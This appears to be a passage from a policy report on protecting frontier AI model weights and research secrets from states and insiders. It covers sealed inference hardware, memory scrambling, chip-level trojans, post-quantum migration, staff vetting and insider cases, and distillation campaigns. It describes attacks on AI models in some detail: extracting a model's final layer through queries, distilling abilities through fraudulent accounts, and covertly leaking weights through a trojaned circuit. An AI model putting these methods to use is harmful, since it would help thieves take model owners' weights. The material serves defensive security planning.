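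The module has to contain more than a memory chip with a lock. Suppose it stored one layer of the model and multiplied any list of numbers it received by the weights. With a small table of weights, a thief could ask for this calculation:

(3 5; 2 7) × (1; 0) = (3; 2)

Sending (1; 0) returns the table's first column, and sending (0; 1) returns the second, so a thief could read a layer with 10,000 columns in 10,000 requests without opening the memory. The module must therefore run the entire model, accept only text, and return only finished text. The trillion-parameter example would need at least 20 accelerators in one sealed case, which is closer to a small server rack than to a chip.

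Such a rack would suit a finished model, but it would be much less useful for training, which constantly changes the weights, or for researchers who study them. It would also take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer has to influence an accelerator's design while the manufacturer is still planning it, and can't add these features later. A government could order the work now and guarantee to buy the result, but it would have to protect its next few models with chips already on sale.

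### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues offer a cheaper measure that works on existing chips. Ordinary AI software stores the weights in long, unbroken blocks of memory, roughly in the order the model uses them, so a thief who copies the raw memory can tell where each layer begins. Their program, CloakLM, shuffles the layers as they load and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also fills the link between host and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over it.

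They tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without the defence, they copied the memory and reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. The meaningless traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

The protection added very little overhead. Answers arrived with no measurable delay, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. At that rate, the 2-terabyte model would need an extra 37 minutes each time it started, or less if many accelerators loaded their parts at once.

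The evidence that a thief couldn't reassemble the model is weaker than it looks, because the simulated thief just tried possible orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 pieces, which can go in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, so this method was bound to fail. A skilled thief would instead look for pieces whose numbers fit together. Brown and colleagues had some success realigning weights that they had rearranged in a different way, so a planner should expect an intelligence agency to succeed here too.

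CloakLM also assumes that the host is honest. An attacker who controls the host can read the map showing where each piece went. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder, and don't claim to make it impossible. CloakLM is still worth using, especially against a technician with a few minutes at the rack, but it can't replace an enclosure.

### Taiwanese chips and Chinese components

All of these defences depend on the chip doing what its designer intended, but the companies that design American accelerators usually don't manufacture them. Harris and Harris note that AI chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan, where Chinese intelligence has strong reasons to recruit factory staff. A blockade could also stop deliveries.

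Much of the rest of the data centre comes from China. Harris and Harris write that most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They are especially worried about the small management computer on each server, which keeps working when the server is off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the chips for these computers, including those in every Nvidia DGX server. A spy service that corrupted ASPEED's products could get into many of the world's AI servers.

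A malicious change to a chip can be very small. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) altered a circuit so that it read a model's weights from memory and hid them in normal Wi-Fi signals, one byte per transmission. The change increased the logic in use by about 1 percent, from 35,751 units to 36,104. Under good conditions, a nearby receiver could collect their largest model within two hours.

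The models were small ones for portable devices, and the prototype had no AI accelerator. At a thousand transmissions per second, the 2-terabyte model would take 63 years to leak, and an SL5 site bans wireless devices anyway. But a 32-byte key would need only 32 transmissions, so a corrupted chip is more dangerous if it handles keys.

Inspection works best against crude tampering. An X-ray can reveal an extra chip on a circuit board, and electrical tests can expose many counterfeits. Neither is likely to reveal a few altered transistors among the 208 billion in a Blackwell accelerator. A laboratory can grind a chip away layer by layer and compare it with the design, but that destroys the chip and can't confirm that the next one is unaltered.

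If a spy has replaced 20 chips in a delivery of 20,000, a laboratory that destroys 100 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of including even one of them:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the factory altered the master pattern, every chip made from it would have the flaw, and an inspector who can recognise the flaw might need only one sample. Sampling is therefore better at catching tampering by the factory than at catching a targeted swap in a warehouse.

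Harris and Harris consider screening inadequate against a state that controls large parts of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control everything from the mine to final installation. They say that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years, which is plausible for advanced chips because a new factory needs specialised machines and experienced staff. Harris and Harris redacted the tampering methods that they say make screening inadequate, so outsiders can't judge how common these methods are or how hard they are to detect.

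No large AI project could meet the official's standard soon, but a government doesn't have to replace every part at once. Management chips are a good place to start because they are simpler than accelerators and have great power over the server. Harris and Harris propose an American replacement with few functions, so that inspectors can check the whole design. The government has to assume that some accelerators are corrupt and rely on the air gap, shielding and outgoing cap to keep them from sending anything out.

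### What the December 2026 discoveries change

AES works only if both sides already have the same key. Public-key cryptography lets two machines agree on a key over a line that a spy may be recording. Each machine keeps one number private and publishes another, and the method is secure only if nobody can calculate the private number from the public one. Related mathematics lets a chip sign an attestation and a manufacturer sign firmware, the software built into a device.

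On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

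Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who thinks that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, but that RSA, an older public-key method, might still do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised assuming that both were affected. Valsorda is inferring his view from the official advice, but a planner loses little by following Prince's more cautious advice.

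Neither company's statement mentions AES, and the suspicion is about public-key methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a new attack in July on a shortened version of AES that no production system uses. A weight file encrypted with full AES should therefore still be safe if its key is. But if the operator ever sent that key to another site under a weak public-key method, a spy who recorded the message could work out the key and open any stolen copy of the file.

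The NSA (2026) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Changing the key now protects new messages and files, but not the copies adversaries already have. Weights that a spy decrypts in 2030 may be out of date, but secret training records and good research methods could still be valuable. The owner should list everything that has left the site under older encryption methods and plan as if a rival will eventually read it.

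A small government project can avoid some of this risk by not using public-key methods between its sites. Couriers can deliver AES keys by hand, as armed forces did with earlier cipher keys long before the internet. Ten sites need 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 keys for each pair to have its own, which is manageable, but a company with millions of customers can't deliver keys this way.

The post-quantum standards may not stay secure forever either. Days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research that weakened the mathematics behind two of them, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The company said that its method posed no practical threat, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run. Engineers can combine a post-quantum method with an older one so that a spy has to break both. They should also choose encryptors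 that can accept a new method later, which is called cryptographic agility. These encryptors need spare memory and processing power, because a signature under one of the new standards can be 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 for a common older type.

The key that an accelerator uses to check its maker's firmware may be permanently built into its circuits, and the NSA warns that such parts may be impossible to update after purchase. An attacker who learned to forge the maker's signature could install malicious firmware that the chip would accept as genuine. The only complete fix would be to replace the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing 20,000 accelerators would cost $600 million.

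Otto reports that new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A government ordering a cluster now should apply that rule to the accelerators' built-in keys as well as to the network equipment. For chips it already owns, it can require a second signature on all firmware and check that signature on a separate, replaceable device before the firmware reaches the accelerator.

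## Choosing, dividing and watching the staff

An employee allowed into a weight enclave does not have to break its encryption or cross its air gap. Spies and leakers have gained this kind of access to several well-guarded state projects, usually because an ordinary precaution was weak or missing.

### What insiders have taken

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British subject, reached Los Alamos in August 1944 with a team of British scientists. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including the size of its core and the arrangement of the explosives that squeezed it. Vetting failed because Britain's security service, MI5, let him do secret work despite reports from the 1930s that he was a communist, and because the Americans accepted Britain's assurance instead of investigating him themselves.

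Theodore Hall joined the laboratory at 18. In October 1944, on leave at home in New York, he looked for a Soviet contact and volunteered to help. He supplied an early account of how the plutonium bomb worked. A background check would probably not have caught him, because he approached the Soviets only after months at the laboratory. Dividing up knowledge might have limited what he could give away. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what the job required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on regular meetings where scientists could discuss the whole bomb.

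Neither spy knew about the other, so Soviet physicists could check one account against the other. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a near copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians usually estimate that spying saved it one to two years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information.

WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7 in March 2017, seven months after the Shadow Brokers began releasing the NSA's. Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA unit that wrote the tools, had copied the backup files in April 2016. He had fallen out with a colleague, and managers had withdrawn some of his administrator rights but left him another means of access.

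The CIA's internal review found that users shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and that most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments. The agency had logged so little user activity that the reviewers could only say that Schulte took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps 34 terabytes. Thirty-four terabytes would be 17 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

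The closest AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he was founding one Chinese company and discussing a job as chief technology officer of another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

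Google had software meant to stop confidential files from leaving. According to prosecutors, Ding got around it by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those (TechTarget, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. Google found the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor event in Beijing.

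In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The trade-secret verdicts stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing. It should worry a planner that a theft the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) still went unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

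The short sentence is also a weak deterrent. A state can punish the theft of its own secrets much more severely than trade-secret law punished the theft of Google's. Schulte, for example, got 40 years, though partly for unrelated crimes.

### Vetting and the five staff tiers

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close their jobs bring them to the weights and to critical equipment. The lowest tier has ordinary corporate access, and the highest consists of the custodians who handle the weights. Each tier brings more checks and duties:

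| Tier | Vetting | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire | Sign a secrecy agreement and accept monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Background questionnaire | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Questionnaire, plus interviews with the person and with references | Give notice of travel, accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Follow special rules for custodians, accept restrictions after leaving |

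The questionnaire is a private version of the SF-86, the form on which applicants for an American security clearance list their past homes, jobs, relatives and foreign contacts. The employer repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Anyone below SenL-5, including a visiting repair technician, needs a constant escort inside the Red Zone.

Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest version of government clearance that a private body could feasibly run, and doubt that it is strong enough. A company has to take much of the questionnaire on trust because it can't search police and intelligence files. Applicants who lie on a company's form usually risk only the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a crime. American law forbids most private employers to give applicants polygraph (lie-detector) tests, which intelligence agencies use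 routinely. Strict privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may make even monitoring difficult for a private employer.

A later version of the rules, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, therefore offers a second route, in which a government investigates the staff and decides whom to clear. It rates this route as stronger but notes that it may need new legal authority. A state project would have this route from the start.

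Government vetting also has gaps. Edward Snowden, a contractor who took a huge number of secret NSA files in 2013, held a top-secret clearance. Brickfield's *Improving Scrutiny of Clearance Applicants* (2014) reports that an official review found his latest reinvestigation had failed to give "a comprehensive picture" of him. Specialists told Harris and Harris that clearances take too long and that investigators ignore useful evidence, much of it public. One said investigators may miss a criminal record if the applicant has moved to another county.

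The US government has since put people in most positions under continuous vetting, which the *PV Basics Fact Sheet* describes as a routine check for new information that could change the decision to trust someone. This would reveal an arrest or sudden bankruptcy much sooner than an interview every few years, but it would not have identified Hall, whose only relevant act was a private conversation.

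### Ten spies among ten thousand people

Even a good test is a poor way to find spies, because there are so few of them. In 2003 the US National Academies illustrated this with a polygraph. They imagined a fairly accurate test and 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies. The examiner can set the test to be suspicious or lenient:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
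|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 |

On the suspicious setting, 1,606 people fail, and only 8 of them are spies:

8 ÷ 1,606 ≈ 0.5%, or about 1 in 200

An employer who dismissed everyone who failed would lose 16 percent of the loyal staff and still keep two spies out of ten. In a project with 500 researchers, about 80 innocent people would be dismissed, many of whom a rival would be glad to hire. With the lenient setting, nearly all loyal staff pass, but so do eight spies out of ten.

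A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose investigators go through the bank records and travel of everyone who failed the first check, and this flags 80 percent of the spies and 10 percent of the loyal people. About 160 loyal people and 6 spies remain under suspicion, or 1 spy in 26. That group is small enough to investigate thoroughly, but four of the original ten spies have passed one check or the other.

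Spies can also train to pass a polygraph. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed two before his arrest in 1994. An employee who is loyal when tested may later run into debt, quarrel with a manager or come under threat. The polygraph may still be worth using, since some people confess when they face it and it deters others from applying, but passing it shouldn't entitle anyone to work alone with the weights.

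### Dividing what people know

If vetting will miss some spies, the project should limit what each member of staff can reach. Under the usual rule, "need to know", people with a clearance may see a secret only if their work requires it. Offices often apply this rule loosely, except in the most sensitive American programmes, which keep a list of the people allowed in.

An AI project could apply the same method to its training recipe. The people who select the data don't have to know the architecture, and the people who maintain the cooling system don't have to know about either. But ideas are harder to contain than weights. Harris and Harris say they were hearing about companies' secret training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no right to know.

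Companies have begun to divide their offices. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, November 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off some of its work. Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Dividing the staff slows research. Oppenheimer wanted open meetings because a physicist stuck on one problem might get the answer from someone working on another, and AI researchers also borrow ideas from each other. A sensible compromise is to let people talk freely within teams of perhaps twenty and have a few senior researchers carry ideas between teams. They would know almost everything, so they would need the strictest vetting.

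System administrators are the other exception, because they often have access to every file on a network regardless of compartment rules. Both Snowden and Schulte had administrator rights. Encrypting each team's files with keys that the administrators don't hold would let them repair the machines without being able to read the files.

### Two people for every dangerous act

A two-person rule means that nobody can copy weights, change a key or enter the server room alone. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA introduced one for system administrators. Thiergart and colleagues require two approvals for sensitive operations on the weights, at least one from a SenL-5 custodian. They want software or split keys to enforce this, so that a friendly colleague can't waive it.

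The rule works best against a lone thief. Two spies working together can defeat it, and how easily they can do so depends on how partners are chosen. Suppose a site has 20 custodians, two of whom spy for the same country, and assigns one pair to each of its 250 shifts a year.

With fixed pairs, there is a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5 percent, that the spies are partners. If they are, they have the whole year to themselves. If the site instead draws a new pair at random for each shift, there are 190 possible pairs, and the chance that the spies share at least one shift in the year is:

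1 − (189 ÷ 190)²⁵⁰ ≈ 73%

Random pairing is therefore worse against a theft that takes five minutes, such as copying a key, but better against one that takes weeks. NIST, whose rules Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating the duty to discourage collusion, and this does make it harder for a spy to win over a regular partner. Pairs alone aren't enough, so the site should also search people as they leave and require a third approval, from someone in another building, for any copy of the weights.

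Carelessness is a more common danger than a second spy. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may not have known about any theft. Someone who scans another person's badge as a favour may also approve a request without reading it, so a project should occasionally submit a fake request to see who signs it.

### Watching for theft

Like the polygraph, monitoring will flag some innocent employees, but a well-chosen alarm does so far less often. Very few employees, for example, have an innocent reason to plug an unregistered drive into a server at night. If an alarm wrongly flags one person in 10,000 on any given day, a site with 2,000 staff will have a false alarm about every five days, and a small security team can investigate each one.

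Alarms for unusually large transfers would have missed Ding, because two thousand pages of plain text come to about 6 megabytes, less than many photographs. An air-gapped network would have kept him from reaching a personal cloud account, but he could still have memorised the most important pages or copied them by hand.

Managers may notice trouble before any software does. NIST says there is compelling evidence that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Schulte's bosses knew about his quarrel well before he copied the files. Thiergart and colleagues want security, legal and personnel staff to tell each other about such signs and to suspend someone's access when enough of them accumulate. Most angry employees never steal anything, so the first response should be to help with the problem and quietly narrow the person's access.

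OpenAI and Anthropic are now hiring people with experience of this work. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told American financial regulators that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join.

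These recruits know how spies work, but they no longer have the legal powers of their old jobs. A former FBI agent at OpenAI can't get a warrant to tap a suspect's phone. Security staff also need monitoring. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counter-intelligence agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than twenty years, and the bureau once assigned him to study the cases that his own spying had caused.

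### When people leave

Theft is a particular risk in the weeks around a resignation. Ding downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer less than two weeks before leaving Google. A project should withdraw employees' access to the weights as soon as they resign, then review several months of their activity.

Employees who leave still remember what they learned. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict what SenL-5 staff may do after they leave, but a company can do little to enforce such a rule. In California, where many AI companies are based, a contract that bars someone from joining a competitor is generally void. But a government can require lifelong secrecy, review what former staff publish and prosecute those who disclose secrets.

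Paying departing researchers to stay out of the field may work better than threatening them. If 30 leave each year and the state pays each of them $1 million a year for two years, the scheme costs $60 million a year, far less than a training run that costs billions. After two years, much of what they know will be out of date. Some will refuse the offer, because two years away may end a career in such a fast-moving field.

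### Foreign-born researchers

Harris and Harris give the strongest warning about staff with ties to China. They write that Chinese intelligence pressures people through their relatives and property in China, starting with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's medical care or career, and escalating to imprisonment. A former national security executive told them that during a power cut at Berkeley, Chinese students panicked because they would miss a compulsory online check-in. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals.

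These accounts are anonymous, and the share of foreign-born researchers is one person's estimate. But states do threaten relatives, and ignoring this when deciding who may handle the weights would be reckless. The dispute is over whether to exclude people by nationality.

Excluding foreign-born researchers would do the project great harm. If more than half the researchers are foreign-born, even a rule that admitted naturalised citizens could remove a large part of the team. The Manhattan Project depended on immigrants and refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. The people a state turns away may also go to work for its rival. In 1950 the United States withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communism. It let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme.

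A citizens-only rule would also miss many spies. Hall, Ames, Hanssen and Schulte were all born in the United States. Fuchs was a foreigner there, but he spied from conviction and nobody had threatened his family. Harris and Harris themselves say that China puts pressure on some American citizens of Chinese origin, so citizenship is a poor guide to the danger they describe. Ding is a Chinese national, but the court found no proof that he meant to help the Chinese government, and the prospect of founding a company would have tempted an engineer from any country.

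Harris and Harris want the government to vet and clear top foreign researchers instead of banning them, and to expand Limited Access Authorization, an American scheme that lets non-citizens see specified secrets without holding a full clearance. This is better because investigators can ask each researcher about the people who could be threatened, where those people live and what property is at risk, and then limit the researcher's access accordingly. They should ask citizens the same questions.

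A state can also reduce the pressure on its staff, for example by helping a researcher's parents to emigrate. It should promise that anyone who reports a threat promptly will keep a job, though not necessarily the same one. Staff who expect to be dismissed for reporting a threat will hide it, and the foreign service can then blackmail them over hiding it too. Treating everyone of Chinese descent as a suspect would discourage reports from the people the project most needs to hear from.

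### Reporting wrongdoing in a secret project

Employees also need a safe way to report their own managers. Researchers told Harris and Harris that executives at some leading laboratories had shut down calls for better security. One former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that would have let any employee take model weights unnoticed. The company's testers had recorded it, but the researcher said it went unrepaired for months. OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. Outsiders and colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't tell whether he was really fired for the alleged leak or for the memo.

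Secrecy makes the problem worse. Someone at an ordinary company whose complaint goes nowhere can call a regulator or a journalist, but in a classified project, calling a journalist may be a crime. An employee who finds that managers are hiding a failed safety test or using the AI illegally may therefore have to choose between silence and a leak. Someone who decides to leak may take far more than evidence of the wrongdoing, as Snowden did.

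American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who acts as an internal watchdog. Credible complaints then go to the intelligence committees in Congress, but they pass through the head of the agency, who can delay them. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for weeks after the legal deadline. Edward Snowden said the whistleblower protections in force when he leaked documents in 2013 did not cover contractors like him.

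A state AI project could avoid some of these faults by giving its inspector an office on the site, full clearance and direct access to the legislature's committees. The law should bar managers from revoking the clearance of someone who complains, since losing it ends a career as surely as being fired. The project's monitoring team should not be able to see records of who visits the inspector.

The main objection is that every inspector and committee member who learns the project's secrets is another person a spy could recruit. But a few inspectors add little to the risk from a staff of hundreds, and most complaints about safety or illegal use can be investigated without seeing the weights or the training code.

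## Stopping others from learning how the model works

A rival can study the model's outputs, pick up its builders' ideas or take apart a captured copy, all without getting a spy onto the site. Most of the public evidence is about studying outputs, because AI companies have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this in 2026.

### Copying abilities from answers

Distillation requires only a model's answers. A developer who wants a better programming model collects many thousands of programming problems, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The developer then runs the code, throws out whatever fails, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10 percent, the training program records an error of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 and adjusts the weights to raise that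 probability. At 60 percent, the error is about 0.5. After enough examples, the student also answers new problems much as the teacher would.

The teacher can also score the student's attempts so that reinforcement learning can reward the best ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests for such scoring. It also describes prompts that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning steps that might have led there, which teach a student more than the answer alone.

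A narrow ability can transfer very well from one model to another. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 describes training a model of 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. That model scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same base model scored only 47 percent when it was trained by reinforcement learning without R1's examples.

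Copying everything a model can do is much harder. Brown and colleagues note that a model trained on another model's answers usually performs well below the original. The copy learns little about subjects its developer never asked the original about, and the developer needs a good base model to start with. The answers also don't contain the original's architecture or training method. Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with biological weapons.

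Much of the security around a model's weights does nothing to prevent distillation, because the distiller never needs access to them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half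 its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. It says technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to extract their models' abilities that month, according to Just Security.

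The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

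That month the American government repeated the accusation. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) named six companies and asserted that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the campaign had used a new way around its encryption, but it offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

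China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It argued that distillation is a common practice that American companies use too (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Outside researchers had already complained in July about a lack of evidence that Moonshot distilled its Kimi K3 model, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some American companies also oppose sweeping restrictions on distillation. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a joint letter in which Nvidia's chief executive, Meta, Microsoft and others ask instead for narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction.

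Chinese developers probably did use American models on a large scale. Several companies reported it separately, and the ministry's defence of distillation in general doesn't explain the fake accounts. It is much less certain that distillation is the core of their work. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 150 million tokens, while DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Good examples are far more useful than average text, as the R1 experiment showed, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies. But the agencies' advisory also appears to be wrong in listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, since they came out in August and September 2025.

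### Recovering weights through questions

Questions can also reveal some of the weights themselves. At the end of its calculation, a language model has a list of numbers called the hidden state, often several thousand long. It multiplies this list by a table of weights to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose a toy model has only one number in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary, with weights 2, 1 and 3:

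- Hidden state 1 gives the scores (2, 1, 3).
- Hidden state 4 gives the scores (8, 4, 12).

Every list of scores is a multiple of the others, so an outsider who sees a few can work out that the hidden state is a single number and that the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 3. For a real model, the outsider needs thousands of lists and some linear algebra.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's small models Ada and Babbage. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the whole final layer of each, apart from an ambiguity like the unknown scale in the toy example. They also learned that the models' hidden states contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. The attack relied on options that let customers see some token probabilities and push chosen tokens up or down. OpenAI and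 Google have since changed their services to make the attack harder.

The final layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a hidden state of 16,000 numbers, it would have 3.2 billion weights, about 0.3 percent of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. Published methods for recovering every weight by querying a model work only on far smaller and simpler networks. A state can easily block the known attack by returning only text, with no scores and no way to adjust them.

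### Why a small group of users is safer

The state system in the earlier example gave 360 analysts ten pages each per day. If each page counts as one exchange, a single spy among them who wanted to match DeepSeek's 150,000 would need:

150,000 ÷ 10 = 15,000 days ≈ 41 years

An intruder who could read every analyst's answers could collect that many in only 42 days, but would need more than 12 years to collect 16 million. The intruder also can't open another thousand accounts, and a security team can easily review what 360 known people ask. For example, the team would question a shipping analyst who keeps asking for worked solutions to programming problems.

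This protection weakens as the model's answers spread. If 100,000 soldiers each receive ten pages a day, the model produces a million pages a day, and a rival that obtained 1 percent of them would have 150,000 pages in 15 days. The rival could take them from infected laptops, a contractor's archive or an ally's network without asking the model a question, so the operator could not stop the collection by closing suspicious accounts.

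In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers buying other people's conversations with a model harder to stop than direct requests to it. ClawBeat reports that some of the laboratories accused of distillation bought transcripts from resellers. Stolen conversations make a less efficient training set because the rival can't choose the questions, but a military archive would be full of the tasks that a foreign army wants its own model to learn.

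The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A state should avoid this on a military system, because a false alarm would give a real soldier a worse answer. The state can instead delete old conversations, block bulk downloads and give most users conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Hiding the reasoning makes mistakes harder to catch, so analysts who check important answers should still be able to see it inside the secure site. Allies can often manage with finished reports instead of access to the model.

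### Why ideas escape more easily than weights

An operator can confine weights to a few servers, but researchers need algorithmic insights on their laptops and in meetings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal these insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of staff in conversation and exploiting former employees. The experts they consulted thought that even an amateur could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also reveal one team's secrets to another.

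The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. An organisation at any insight security level also needs RAND's protections for weights at the same level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, restrictions on code hidden in documents |
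| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Code-named compartments, clear desks, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Intelligence agencies on standard operations | Air-gapped research networks, soundproof rooms, planted false details that identify a leaker |
| ISL5 | The most capable states, on top priorities (most operations) | No remote work, living quarters on site, separate suppliers for each compartment |

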